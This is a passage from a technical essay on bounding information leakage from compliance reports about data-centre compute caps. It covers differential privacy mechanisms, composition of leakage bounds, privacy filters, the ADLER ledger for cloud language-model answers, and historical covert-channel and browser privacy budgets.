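The noisy stream leaks only 2.9 bits because it is nearly useless for finding two breaches. Two real failures raise the expected number of reported failures by less than one, while chance alone typically moves the actual count by eight or nine. If a Verifier accepted a 5% risk of accusing an honest Prover, the yearly total would give it a 95% chance of catching a cheat only if the Prover broke the cap on about 60 days or more.

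Individual reports are also unreliable. If every level were equally likely, only 6% of reported failures would be real. Investigating each one would give the Verifier about 98 occasions a year to look more closely at an honest Prover's computing, and could easily reveal more than the noise had hidden.

The designer can trade false alarms against missed breaches, but the inequality that Sarwate and colleagues explain limits this trade. At *ε* = 1, cutting false alarms to 1% of compliant days means missing at least 97% of breaches. For randomised response to give only one false alarm a year, *ε* would have to be about 5.9. The min-capacity would then be 0.996 bits a day, so the noise would protect almost nothing.

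Repeating the check doesn't solve the problem either. As with the noisy chip count, the majority of several answers is more reliable than one, but each answer adds to the total *ε*:

| Noisy answers about one day, at *ε* = 1 | Chance that the majority is wrong | Total *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1 |
| 5 | 12.4% | 5 |
| 11 | 4.8% | 11 |
| 23 | 0.9% | 23 |

The last column uses the simplest rule for repeated releases, under which *k* releases at *ε* each have a total privacy loss of *kε*. A single answer at *ε* ≈ 4.7 would be as accurate as the 23 answers combined. If the Verifier needs a reliable verdict, adding less noise to one answer is better than averaging many noisier ones.

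Randomised response at *ε* = 1 is a worse choice than an error-free device that can report at most two failures a year. It lowers the annual limit from 365 bits to 200 and makes some verdicts wrong, while the cap on failures lowers the limit to 16 bits without introducing any errors.

### Paying mainly for failures

The *sparse vector technique* uses noise more economically. It adds noise to the load and the cap before comparing them, so verdicts are likely to be wrong only when the load is close to the cap. In the basic version, which Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer (2020), in *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, describe, the random amounts follow the Laplace distribution. This is symmetric around zero and has a *scale*, which equals the average size of the noise. If the load is the number of busy chips and the protected record is one chip's work, the daily check runs as follows:

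1. Before the first day, the device adds noise of scale 2/*ε* to the cap and keeps the result secret.
2. Each day it adds fresh noise of scale 4/*ε* to the load and compares the two noisy numbers.
3. If the load is below the cap, it reports "pass" and continues. Otherwise it reports "fail" and stops.

The whole stream is *ε*-differentially private, whether it lasts a week or a decade. Passes add little privacy loss because the secret cap is random. Suppose one more chip is busy every day. If the cap were also one chip higher, every "pass" would be at least as likely as before, and the higher cap is nearly as probable as the original. This one random choice protects all the passes together, so their privacy loss is counted only once. A higher cap makes a "fail" less likely, however, so each failure needs its own protection.

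Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give the noise for a stream that stops at the *c*th failure. They divide *ε* into *ε*<sub>1</sub> for the cap and *ε*<sub>2</sub> for the loads. If one record can change a day's load by at most Δ, the scales are

cap: Δ/*ε*<sub>1</sub>  loads: 2*c*Δ/*ε*<sub>2</sub>

The comparison is most accurate when *ε*<sub>1</sub> : *ε*<sub>2</sub> = 1 : (2*c*)<sup>2/3</sup>. For two failures, *ε* = 1 and Δ = 1 chip, the noise scales are about 3.5 chips for the cap and 5.6 for the loads. If changing a record always moves every day's load in the same direction, as adding a chip does, half as much noise on the loads gives the same *ε*<sub>2</sub>.

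Lyu and colleagues also quote a guarantee of accuracy for streams that stop at the first failure. With probability 1 − *β*, the technique classifies all *k* loads correctly if every load before the last is at least *α* below the cap and the last is at least *α* above or below it, where

*α* = 8Δ ( ln *k* + ln (2/*β*) ) / *ε*

This gives a margin of about 77 chips for a year of verdicts with *ε* = 1 and a 5% risk of any error. *Function Privatization in the Local Model* (2026) divides *ε* differently and proves smaller margins. With 95% probability, the stream stops by the first day when the load is at least 22 chips over the cap, and it doesn't stop on a day when the load is more than 40 chips under the cap. These margins are small for a data centre with 100,000 chips.

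The technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues examined six versions, and only two (their own and one from a 2014 textbook) gave the privacy claimed for them. One faulty version reported the noisy load whenever it crossed the cap, which leaked information about the secret cap. Two others set no limit on the number of failures. Even the paper that first exposed several of these errors contained a mistaken proof. Negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for a computer-checked proof. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) provides one for a version in which the questions are fixed in advance, as they are for a daily check against the same cap.

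Later versions allow more failures for the same noise. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) uses a version that needs no noise on the cap. Its privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of failures, provided the parties accept a small probability *δ* that the guarantee breaks. Kaplan and colleagues count each record's failures separately and drop a record once it has contributed to too many. This helps when different records cause different failures, but in a data centre that breaks its cap, most of the same chips are probably busy each time.

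A "pass" is nearly free only when measured by *ε*, and it still counts towards a limit in bits.

### Which record to protect

The main objection to differential privacy in this setting is that it protects one record, while a state's secret is often a total over many thousands of chips. A procedure that is *ε*-differentially private for one record is *kε*-differentially private for a group of *k*, and a larger *ε* means weaker protection. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists this rule, called *group privacy*, among the definition's basic properties. At *ε* = 1, someone trying to detect a change in one record must have a false-alarm or miss rate of at least 27%. For a change in ten records, that guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.005%.

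The designer can choose a larger record, but must then add more noise. Suppose the data centre has 102,400 chips, so that each load level stands for 100 of them. For a stream that stops at the first failure, with *ε* = 1 and a 5% risk of error over the year, the formula that Lyu and colleagues quote gives these margins:

| Protected record | Largest change in a day's load | Margin needed on each side of the cap |
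|---|---|---|
| One chip on one day | 1 chip | 77 chips (0.8 levels) |
| A customer who rents 20 chips | 20 chips | 1,534 chips (15 levels) |
| A training run on 10,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 767,000 chips (7.5 times the whole site) |
| The whole site | 102,400 chips | 7.9 million chips (77 times the whole site) |

Protecting **a chip-day** takes little noise but is seldom worthwhile. The same noise would even protect one chip for the whole year, because the technique allows a record to affect every day's load. But a 60-day training run on 10,000 chips is 600,000 chip-days, so the guarantee for the run weakens to 600,000*ε*, which is no protection. The verdicts would be right on nearly every day and would reveal as much about the site's total as an error-free stream.

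**A training run** is closer to what a state wants to hide. But hiding one would take enough noise to mask 10,000 chips, and only 2,400 chips separate the cap from full capacity, so the Verifier could not tell a breach from a day of low use.

Treating **the whole site** as one record gives the strongest guarantee. If that record covers everything the site does in a year, then *u* = 1 in the theorem of Alvim and colleagues, and the entire stream leaks at most 1.44 bits at *ε* = 1, however many verdicts it contains. With randomised response, each of the 365 verdicts could then use only 1/365 of *ε*, and the device would have to flip 49.9% of them.

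The guarantee also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some definitions consider only adding or removing a record. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues showed that replacing one record with another then counts as two changes, which weakens the guarantee from *ε* to 2*ε*. By this measure, a guarantee about adding a chip's work would be half as strong for a chip that switched from one job to another.

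Correlated records weaken the protection further. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) points out that differential privacy does not stop an observer from working out a secret from correlations between records. The chips in a large training run work in step, so a Verifier who learns that the run was under way also learns what each chip was doing, even if no single chip had much effect on the verdict.

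Noise suits a cloud provider that wants to hide the activity of small customers. In the example with 20 rented chips, an honest provider would stay 15 levels below the cap to avoid false alarms, giving up about 1.5% of its permitted load, and the Verifier could still reliably detect loads more than 15 levels above the cap. A state that wants to hide its total load can more simply send fewer verdicts. One error-free verdict a year leaks at most 1 bit, less than the 1.44 bits that the site-wide guarantee allows at *ε* = 1.

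## Combining verdicts with other reported data in one total

An agreement would probably require more than verdicts, and limits that hold for two reports separately can fail when the Verifier reads them together. Suppose the data centre sends two numbers a day. The first is a random number from 1 to 1,024. The second is the day's load level plus that random number, minus 1,024 if the sum is above 1,024. Whatever the load, each number by itself is equally likely to be any value in that range, so it reveals nothing about the load. But a Verifier with both can subtract the first from the second, add back 1,024 if needed, and get the exact level. This is a one-time pad, with the random number as the key.

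The min-capacity formula gives the same answer. Each number's channel table has 1/1,024 in every cell, so the largest entries of its 1,024 columns add up to 1, and log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits. The table for the pair has 1,024 × 1,024 columns, each with a largest entry of 1/1,024. These add up to 1,024, and log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 bits.

A device that reuses its random numbers could produce a treaty report like this by accident. If it adds the same noise to the training load and the total load, the Verifier can subtract the first figure from the second, which cancels the noise and gives the exact amount of work other than training.

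### When the bits may be added

The sum of two min-capacities is a safe limit if the reports' randomness is independent once the secret is known. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, write this condition as

*C*(*x*, (*y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>)) = *C*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) × *C*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>)

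where *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are the tables of the two reports and *C* is the table of the pair. The reports can still resemble each other. A verdict and an energy figure both respond to a busy day, and the condition allows this. It rules out only randomness that the two reports share. The limit then follows in three steps:

1. The largest value of a product can't exceed the product of the largest values. Each column of the pair's table therefore has a largest entry no bigger than the largest entries of the two original columns multiplied together.
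2. Adding up over all pairs of outputs gives at most the sum for the first report times the sum for the second.
3. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the pair's min-capacity is at most the two min-capacities added together.

If the reports concern separate secrets that can vary freely, such as the loads on two different days, the pair's min-capacity equals the sum.

A weaker condition is enough when later reports depend on earlier ones, a case Smith covered in his 2012 talk. The parties have to count the bits each report could reveal to a Verifier who has already read all the previous ones. In the one-time pad, the first number to arrive counts as 0 bits and the second as 10, whichever order the device sends them in.

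Counting doesn't require independence. Two reports together can't take more forms than the number of forms the first can take times the number the second can take, even if they share all their randomness. For the two numbers in the pad, counting gives 10 bits each, or 20 bits in total, which is safe but twice the size of the secret. The Prover needs independence only where it claims a lower figure because of noise.

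The rule applies to capacities, not to leakage under a particular prior. Suppose the Verifier is 95% sure that the data centre has more than 100,000 chips, and a device answers this question with 90% accuracy. A single "no" isn't enough to change the Verifier's best guess, so one answer has a min-entropy leakage of zero. Two "no" answers are enough, so two answers together leak 0.05 bits. Kawamoto and colleagues add a term to cover such cases, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely secrets. Here that term is 4.2 bits, far more than the actual leakage.

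They get a tighter limit by leaving out very unlikely secrets and allowing for the error. In their example, ten noisy observations of a secret with three possible values leak 0.13 bits. Adding the min-capacities gives a limit of 4.1 bits, and the refined method gives 0.74 bits. But the refined method requires the prior, which a Prover usually doesn't know. Mutual information is easier to add, because under the same independence condition the sum is a valid limit for every prior. The sum exceeds the true leakage by exactly the mutual information between the two reports.

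### What the Verifier knows from elsewhere

The Verifier may also have satellite images, energy data and records of chip purchases. The agreement doesn't release these, so they don't count towards its total. They change the Verifier's prior, and min-capacity holds for every prior. Reports with a total of *L* bits therefore still raise the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at most 2<sup>*L*</sup>. However, the same factor does more damage when the Verifier starts out well informed:

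| Levels the Verifier still considers possible | Chance of naming the level | At most, after 1 bit | At most, after 3 bits | Fewest bits that could bring certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 10 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 6 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 25% | 100% | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Electricity records that narrow the load to eight levels have already given away seven of the ten bits before the first verdict arrives.

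If a spy obtains the device's random numbers, the calculated limit is too low. A randomised verdict at *ε* = 1 has a min-capacity of 0.55 bits, but it can leak a full bit to this spy. The limit from counting is 1 bit in both cases.

The Verifier may also want a secret that the device never measures, such as the launch date of the Prover's next model. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that an observer couldn't have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard, because some prior knowledge can always turn its output into information about someone. A result by Alvim and colleagues limits how much the device can leak about such a secret to the device's own capacity, however closely the secret is correlated with what the device measures.

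In their proof, the correlation is a first channel, from the other secret to the load, and the device is a second. As with noise added to a verdict, two channels in a row leak no more than either one alone. A verdict stream with a limit of 16 bits can therefore leak at most 16 bits about the launch date, the Prover's military plans or anything else. That limit may not offer much protection, since 8.5 bits are enough to single out one launch date in a year.

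The same result holds for additive leakage, the difference between the Verifier's scores before and after a report. For any aim in which the score for a given guess varies by at most 1 point, one verdict can raise the expected score by at most 0.046 points if every level is equally likely. The limit is 0.5 points if the Verifier has narrowed the level to either 990 or 1,010 and considers both equally likely.

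### One unit for bits and epsilon

Different reports may come with different kinds of limit. Counting gives a number of bits for the verdicts, while a noisy energy figure might come with an *ε*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduces a measure called *max-information* that covers both. The max-information between a secret and a report is the smallest *k* for which

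*p*(*x* | *y*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> *p*(*x*)

for every secret *x* and every output *y*. In other words, it is the largest realised leakage of any output. For an error-free verdict this has no limit that holds for every prior, so the paper allows a small failure probability *β*. Take any event that depends on both the secret and the report, such as a correct guess by the Verifier. If it would have probability *p* with a fake report that has the usual distribution but no connection to the secret, then with the real report its probability is at most

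2<sup>*k*</sup> *p* + *β*

The theorem for short outputs says that a report with *N* possible values has

*k* ≤ log<sub>2</sub> (*N*/*β*)

To see why, we can set aside every output with a probability below *β*/*N*. There are at most *N* of these, so their total probability is at most *β*. Every other output has a probability of at least *β*/*N*, and knowing the secret can raise that to at most 1, so it increases by a factor of at most *N*/*β*.

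For an *ε*-differentially private report on *n* records, the theorem is

*k* ≤ *ε n* log<sub>2</sub> *e* ≈ 1.44 *ε n*

with *β* = 0. This follows from group privacy, since any two datasets differ in at most *n* records.

Under the composition rule, the values of *k* add up, and so do the values of *β*. This holds even if each report depends on the earlier ones, as long as each limit is valid whatever the earlier reports contained. The one-time pad doesn't meet this requirement, because a Verifier who has the first number learns everything from the second.

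### Daily verdicts and a monthly energy figure

Suppose the data centre's device can report at most two failures a year, and the data centre also reports its energy use each month, measured as the sum of the daily load levels. One record is one day's load. Changing it can change the monthly sum by at most 1,023 levels. The standard Laplace mechanism, which Ünsal and Önen describe, therefore adds noise of scale 1,023/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1 and *β* at one in a million, the year's account looks like this:

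| Report | Max-information | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, with at most two failures | 36.0 bits | 16.0 bits |
| Twelve noisy energy figures | 52.7 bits | 16.0 bits |
| Total | 88.6 bits | 32.0 bits |

The verdicts can form 66,796 histories, which adds 16 bits to the total, and dividing by *β* adds another 20. Each of the 365 days affects only one monthly energy sum, so the energy figures add 365 × 0.1 × 1.44 bits, or about 53.

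The last column is calculated from the noise. Because the energy figure can take any value, the sum of column maxima becomes an integral, and the min-capacity for a month of *d* days is log<sub>2</sub> (1 + *dε*/2), or about 1.3 bits. The two min-capacities can be added because the error-free verdicts share no randomness with the energy noise.

A Prover who can calculate the min-capacities should prefer the total of 32 bits, which has no failure probability. Max-information is useful when the Prover knows only the *ε* of a procedure, or wants a limit on nearly every individual output as well as the average. If only the average matters, the exact bound on min-entropy leakage for differentially private procedures gives 52.6 bits for the energy figures without any *β*, which makes the shared total 68.6 bits.

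The charge based on *ε* stops being useful as the energy figures become more accurate:

| *ε* | Average error in a month's mean load | Max-information per year | Min-capacity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,410 levels | 5.3 bits | 2.5 bits |
| 0.1 | 341 levels | 53 bits | 16 bits |
| 1 | 34 levels | 527 bits | 48 bits |
| 10 | 3.4 levels | 5,266 bits | 87 bits |

Counting the possible values shows that twelve exact monthly sums could leak at most 179 bits. The theorem's bound for the noisy sums is nearly three times that at *ε* = 1, and at *ε* = 10 it is more than the 3,650 bits in the year's loads. Like the exact bound, the theorem must hold for every procedure with the same *ε*, so it doesn't take into account that this one publishes only twelve numbers.

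The failure probability *β* is also a problem. If it is one in a million, the max-information bound on the chance of a correct guess can't be lower than one in a million. That may be fine for a daily load level, but it is far too high for a random 256-bit key. A min-capacity of 32 bits would limit the chance of guessing that key to 2<sup>−224</sup>.

The total also depends on whether the parties apply the theorem for short outputs to the whole stream or to each verdict. Applied once to a full year of unrestricted verdicts, it gives 365 + 20 = 385 bits. If the parties applied it to each verdict and divided *β* equally among the days, each verdict would add 29.4 bits and the year would total about 10,700. They should count the possible histories of the whole stream first and convert the result only once.

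*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* has a tighter theorem for independent records. That theorem would reduce the number of bits counted for the energy figures at *ε* = 0.1 from 53 to about 10. But training runs last for weeks, so a data centre's daily loads aren't independent.

Records that start out independent may become dependent once the Verifier has read a first report. This matters most for *(ε, δ)-differential privacy*, a weaker guarantee that adds a small number *δ* to the permitted probability of any set of outputs. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) extends max-information to procedures with this guarantee, but only for independent records. It also constructs a case in which a short report followed by an (*ε*, *δ*)-private one reveals the entire dataset, though the opposite order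 would have been safe. A total in max-information should therefore include only reports with *δ* = 0, unless the parties can guarantee both the order and the independence.

### Budgets for reports that depend on each other

Excluding *δ* also rules out a popular way to save on *ε*. Under *basic composition*, the values of *ε* and *δ* simply add up over the reports. *Advanced composition* accepts an extra failure probability *δ′* in return for a lower total. For *k* reports with the same *ε*, that total is

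*ε*(*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1)*k* + *ε* √( 2*k* ln (1/*δ′*) )

For 365 reports at *ε* = 0.01 each, with *δ′* at one in a million, basic composition gives a total *ε* of 3.65 and advanced composition gives 1.04. At *ε* = 0.1 per report, the totals are 36.5 and 13.9. At *ε* = 1, advanced composition gives 728, about twice the basic total of 365, so it gives a lower total only when each report is quite noisy.

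Both theorems let the Verifier choose its questions as it goes along, but the parties have to fix the number of reports and each report's *ε* in advance. A real agreement might be more flexible. For instance, a failed verdict could trigger a detailed report with less noise, and a second failure could trigger another. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, define two tools for this situation:

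- A *privacy filter* enforces a budget. Before each report, it checks the *ε* and *δ* of that report and all earlier ones, and either allows the report or halts the series.
- A *privacy odometer* has no fixed budget. After each report, it gives an upper limit on the total privacy loss so far, and with high probability all of these limits are correct.

Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the values of *ε* actually used works for both tools, but putting the same values into the advanced formula does not. The formula gives a smaller total because, by chance, some outputs increase the privacy loss and others reduce it, so the losses partly cancel out. Someone who can choose when to stop can do so when the loss happens to be high. The researchers gave a filter that is nearly as good as advanced composition, with worse constants. They also proved that an odometer sometimes has to be worse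 than a filter, though only by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset.

Researchers have since tried to save more by designing filters that use more information, but some natural designs are unsafe. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) considers a filter that tracks the whole trade-off between false alarms and missed detections instead of a single *ε*. Such a filter can fail after only two reports if the output of the first determines the choice of the second.

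Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, compare filters given only the reporting plan, filters also given the next procedure, and filters given the actual outputs. In one example, each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting a procedure that publishes the whole database. A filter given the next procedure can stop before that procedure runs, and allows at least 631 reports on average, while a filter given only the plan can allow about one. In another example, most reports reveal nothing and about one in a thousand causes some privacy loss. A filter given the outputs allows at least 415 reports, compared with fewer than two for a filter given only the procedures.

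These examples are deliberately extreme, and a data centre with a fixed reporting schedule would gain much less. Using the actual outputs is also risky, because the stopping time then depends on what the reports revealed. Taylor and colleagues considered filters that use no randomness and decide based only on the privacy loss so far and the procedures still to come. They proved that any such filter either breaks the guarantee for some reporting plan or refuses even a first report in a case where unlimited reports would have been safe.

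The rule that ends the verdict stream at the second failure also depends on actual outputs, but the 16-bit limit already accounts for that.

A filter for min-capacity can be as simple as adding up *ε*. Before each report, the parties work out its min-capacity for a Verifier who has read everything so far. If adding this to the total for earlier reports would exceed the budget, they don't send the report. The total then stays within the budget however later reports depend on earlier ones, which follows from the same three steps as for two reports. The amount added has to cover the worst case for the coming report, so the parties must set it before they know what the report will contain.

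### ADLER, a leakage ledger for written answers

A leakage ledger of this kind already runs in software. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, built ADLER for people who want a powerful AI model in the cloud to help answer questions about private documents. A small model on the user's computer reads the document, and the cloud model sees only a version that the user has approved, such as the question alone. The two models write the answer together:

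1. The cloud model sends its most likely next *tokens* (words or parts of words), along with the probabilities of the 64 best candidates at each position.
2. The user's computer adjusts these probabilities in light of the document and picks each token at random from the result.
3. When its choice differs from the cloud's, it sends back the answer so far and asks the cloud to continue from there.

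The cloud therefore receives only what is in the answer, plus what it might learn from timing, which Yuan and colleagues leave out. The ledger limits what the answer reveals by giving each answer a budget in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Each token uses up an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted probabilities and a public reference built from the cloud's own reply. Once the budget is used up, the remaining tokens follow the public reference. Budgets add up over several answers, so Yuan and colleagues recommend one ledger for each document.

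A budget of *B* nats limits the mutual information between the document and everything the cloud sees. It also limits the chance *r* that the cloud guesses a secret with *m* equally likely values:

*r* ln (*rm*) + (1 − *r*) ln ( (1 − *r*) / (1 − 1/*m*) ) ≤ *B*

A budget of 4 nats (5.8 bits) of mutual information only limits the cloud's chance of guessing a six-digit code to at most 34%. If the same budget limited min-capacity instead, the chance would be at most 55 in a million. The mutual information limit is weaker because it allows an answer that occasionally reveals the whole code, as in Smith's comparison of two programs. To keep the chance to one in a thousand, the mutual information budget would have to be 0.006 nats.

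In practice ADLER did better than its guarantee. The developers hid a six-digit code in each of 48 documents and asked for it. Without a budget, the answers contained the code 46 times. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, they never did. The guarantee does not cover the 16-nat budget, because the code contains only 13.8 nats.

The budgets had a high price in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues gave ADLER school mathematics problems and hid the numbers from the cloud model. With a small model of half a billion parameters on the user's side, a single run gave these results:

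| Budget per answer | Average charge | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nats (23 bits) | 16 nats | 1% |
| 32 nats (46 bits) | 32 nats | 6% |
| 64 nats (92 bits) | 59 nats | 49% |
| Unlimited | 71 nats | 75% |

The cloud model solved 1% of the problems without the numbers and 87% with them. Short answers to questions about documents used far fewer nats. Two-thirds of them used at most 16 nats even without a budget, so a 16-nat limit changed their quality little. If an agreement required a written explanation with each failed verdict, the explanations would use similar amounts of information, and a single one could use more bits than a year of verdicts under the two-failure rule.

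A rival method solved 69% of the problems without revealing any numbers. The cloud model wrote a program for the calculation, and the user's computer ran it on the real numbers and kept the result. Compliance verdicts use the same idea, except that the data centre sends back a short result.

Yuan and colleagues also proved that a ledger can fail if it charges items separately when they share randomness. In the design they warn against, the cloud model proposes a random token from its own probabilities, and the user's computer either accepts it or replaces it. Separately, the proposal reveals nothing about the document and the final token may have only a small charge, but the cloud receives both. If the document had no influence, the computer would accept every proposal, so a single replacement proves that the document had an influence. The public reference gives a replacement a probability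 of zero, which makes the correct charge for the pair infinite. ADLER avoids this because the cloud always proposes its most likely token, which leaves no randomness to share, and the user's computer makes every random choice.

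## Where numerical leakage limits have been tried

ADLER is a research prototype, but numerical leakage limits are at least forty years old. Officials and engineers have tried them on military computers, cloud processors, web browsers, census tables and nuclear warheads.

### One bit per second

In the 1980s the US Defense Department wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. It worried about covert channels between programs on the same machine. For example, a program with access to secret files could fill a shared table to send a 1 or leave space in it to send a 0. A program without that access could then read the bit by trying to open a file, since the attempt would fail if the table was full.

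The department's evaluation criteria of 1985, reprinted in *The Rainbow Books*, set three thresholds for the speed of such channels:

| Speed of the channel | Rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | too high for a secure system | many terminals ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | acceptable in most settings | slow channels can be very costly to reduce further |
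| Over 0.1 bits per second | the system should be able to record its use, where possible | administrators could detect and correct serious leaks |

These reasons concern what computers could do at the time and have little to do with what an enemy could learn. The National Computer Security Center's *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* (1993) says that the two lower figures "are not justified based on any specific policy". It gives two examples to show that no single number suits every secret. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would need about 200 seconds to leak one satellite image. In an hour it would leak 18 images from a collection of 10,000, which the guideline considers negligible. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. For a key used for eight hours, the guideline suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

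Developers had to measure or estimate the top speed of every channel they found. In Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, the guideline calculates about 48 bits per second for the shared-table channel and 0.5 for one that used directories. Developers could remove a channel, add noise to it or slow it with delays. The guideline recommends delays that administrators can adjust, so that each site can choose its own limit after studying the threat.

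Auditing gave only limited protection. The criteria required that a system be able to record the use of covert channels, but not that anyone turn the recording on. Covert messages often rely on the same operations as ordinary work, so an auditor can't always tell the two apart. Even an auditor who found a message couldn't read it if it was encrypted.

The limits also applied to each channel separately. The guideline advises developers to consider channels working together, but notes that the criteria don't require it. The limits also capped the rate of leakage but not the total. At 0.1 bits per second, a channel could send a year of daily loads for the data centre with 1,024 load levels, which is 3,650 bits, in about ten hours.

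US federal rules no longer set fixed numbers. The current control on covert channels, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, leaves a blank for each organisation to fill in its own maximum.

### Slow channels and short secrets

Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, raised a more basic objection in *Covert Channels* (1994). A channel's capacity per second describes very long messages, so it can be zero for a channel that leaks a short secret perfectly.

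In their example, the first bit takes one tick of the clock to send, the second takes two ticks, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is

*n* / (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) → 0

The channel has a capacity of zero, yet it delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error. A simpler example is a channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards, which also has a capacity of zero.

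Some of the safer reporting rules for the data centre have the same property. The release schedule that doubles its interval after every miss and the daily verdict that ends permanently at the second failure both have a long-run leakage rate of zero. But in the first year the schedule can leak up to 27 bits and the daily verdict up to 16, while a fleet size contains only four. A treaty that limited only the long-run rate would allow both rules, even if it set the limit at zero.

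Moskowitz and Kang proposed a *small message criterion* for use alongside capacity. It specifies how long a message the designers will tolerate, and how quickly and accurately it may arrive. They left the values to each system's designers because the right values depend on the secret.

They also calculated how much adding noise to a channel reduces its capacity and slows honest users. In their example, 15 users of a database must all approve every change, and a user with secret access can signal to another by refusing. The system can hide the signal by adding random refusals. If each user refuses 10% of the time, the capacity in their model falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. An honest user then needs nearly five attempts, on average, to make one change.

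### A processor with a limit in bits

A limit on the total number of bits avoids the small-message objection if the total is small enough. Fletcher, Ren and colleagues, in *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel* (2014), designed a processor with such a limit for running programs on private data in the cloud. The user sends encrypted data to the cloud company, and the sealed processor decrypts it and runs the program. The company controls everything outside the processor and is assumed to be an adversary.

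The processor keeps its data in Oblivious RAM, a kind of encrypted memory that it reshuffles with every read or write so that an observer can't tell which item it accessed. But the observer can still see when the processor accesses memory. A malicious program could therefore send the observer a 1 by accessing memory and a 0 by waiting. Accessing memory at a fixed rate would stop this leak, but busy programs would have to wait and idle ones would waste power.

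The design is a compromise between these two:

1. The processor divides the program's run into periods. The first lasts about a second, and each one after that is four times as long as the last.
2. Within a period, it accesses memory at a fixed rate. If the program needs nothing, the processor makes a dummy access that looks the same from outside.
3. At the end of each period, a circuit looks at how busy the memory has been and picks one of four rates for the next period.

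Sixteen periods are enough for a run of about 150 years. The observer learns at most which of the four rates the processor picked in each period, so there are 4<sup>16</sup> possible histories and the limit is 32 bits. The same counting argument gives the limit for a verdict stream.

| Design | Limit on leakage through access times | Running time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | none | 1 | 1 |
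| Oblivious RAM alone | none | 3.35 | 5.27 |
| Oblivious RAM with four rates | 32 bits | 4.03 | 5.89 |
| Oblivious RAM with one fast rate | 0 bits | 3.80 | 8.68 |

With the 32-bit limit, programs took 20% longer to run and used 12% more power than with Oblivious RAM alone. Halving the limit to 16 bits, by making the periods grow faster, slowed programs by another 5% but reduced power use by 3%. These figures come from simulations of standard test programs, and the team did not build a chip.

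The program's finishing time can reveal up to 62 more bits, for a total of 94. Rounding that time up to the next second or so would reduce the 62 bits to 32.

The manufacturer could fix the limit, or users could send their own limit with their data, and the processor could refuse to run under settings that might exceed it. Fletcher and colleagues justify 32 bits by comparing them with the user's data, which typically fill a few kilobytes. They acknowledge that this comparison can mislead, because whoever writes the program can choose which 32 bits to leak. If the data contain a short encryption key, the leaked bits could come from that key.

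The hardest problem was repetition, because the limit becomes 32*N* bits if the company can run the program on the same data *N* times. The researchers showed that cryptographically binding the data to one program and one group of settings does not solve this. Runs can still differ, and so reveal new information, because other traffic on the memory connection changes the program's speed, and the processor may then choose different rates. Their solution is to have the processor delete the decryption key when the user ends the session, which makes the company's copy of the data useless. A compliance device would have a similar weakness if the Verifier could make it check the same day's records again under different conditions.

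### Budgets in the browser

Websites can recognise visitors by combining small facts about their browsers, a practice called fingerprinting. Mozilla's *Analysis of Google's Privacy Budget Proposal* gives the example of someone in North Dakota who uses a test version of Firefox on a recent Mac with a big monitor. Each fact is common enough, but very few people match all of them. Google proposed that the browser estimate how much each fact reveals, keep a total for each website, and block further requests once the total reached a limit, called the *Privacy Budget*. Google wanted sites to be able to place people only in large groups, but it did not settle on a number of bits for the limit.

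Rescorla (2021), in *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget*, explained for Mozilla why such a limit would be hard to use. It is difficult to estimate how much one feature reveals, and harder still for a combination, since the features may be independent or correlated to varying degrees. Websites would also break unpredictably when they reached the limit. Limiting leakage is easier under a compliance agreement, because the parties can fix the short list of permitted outputs in advance and count them, whereas a browser has to serve millions of sites that its makers have never seen.

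No browser had implemented the Privacy Budget, according to Google's documentation. The mikewest repository for *Combating Fingerprinting with a Privacy Budget* has been read-only since January 2024 and describes the proposal as no longer active.

Google did build a second scheme into its Chrome browser. *Shared Storage* let an advertising company save data about a user across many websites, but restricted how the data could leave the browser. There were two exits, each with its own budget:

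- **Choosing a page.** The company's code could use the stored data to pick one of up to eight web addresses, and the browser showed the chosen page in a sealed frame. The choice could carry log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits, which the company received if the user clicked through. Chrome allowed each company's site 12 bits a day.
- **Noisy totals.** The code could also send encrypted reports to a separate service, which added them up over many users and released the totals with noise. Chrome limited how much each user's browser could add to the totals in ten minutes and in a day. The noise could be as weak as *ε* = 64.

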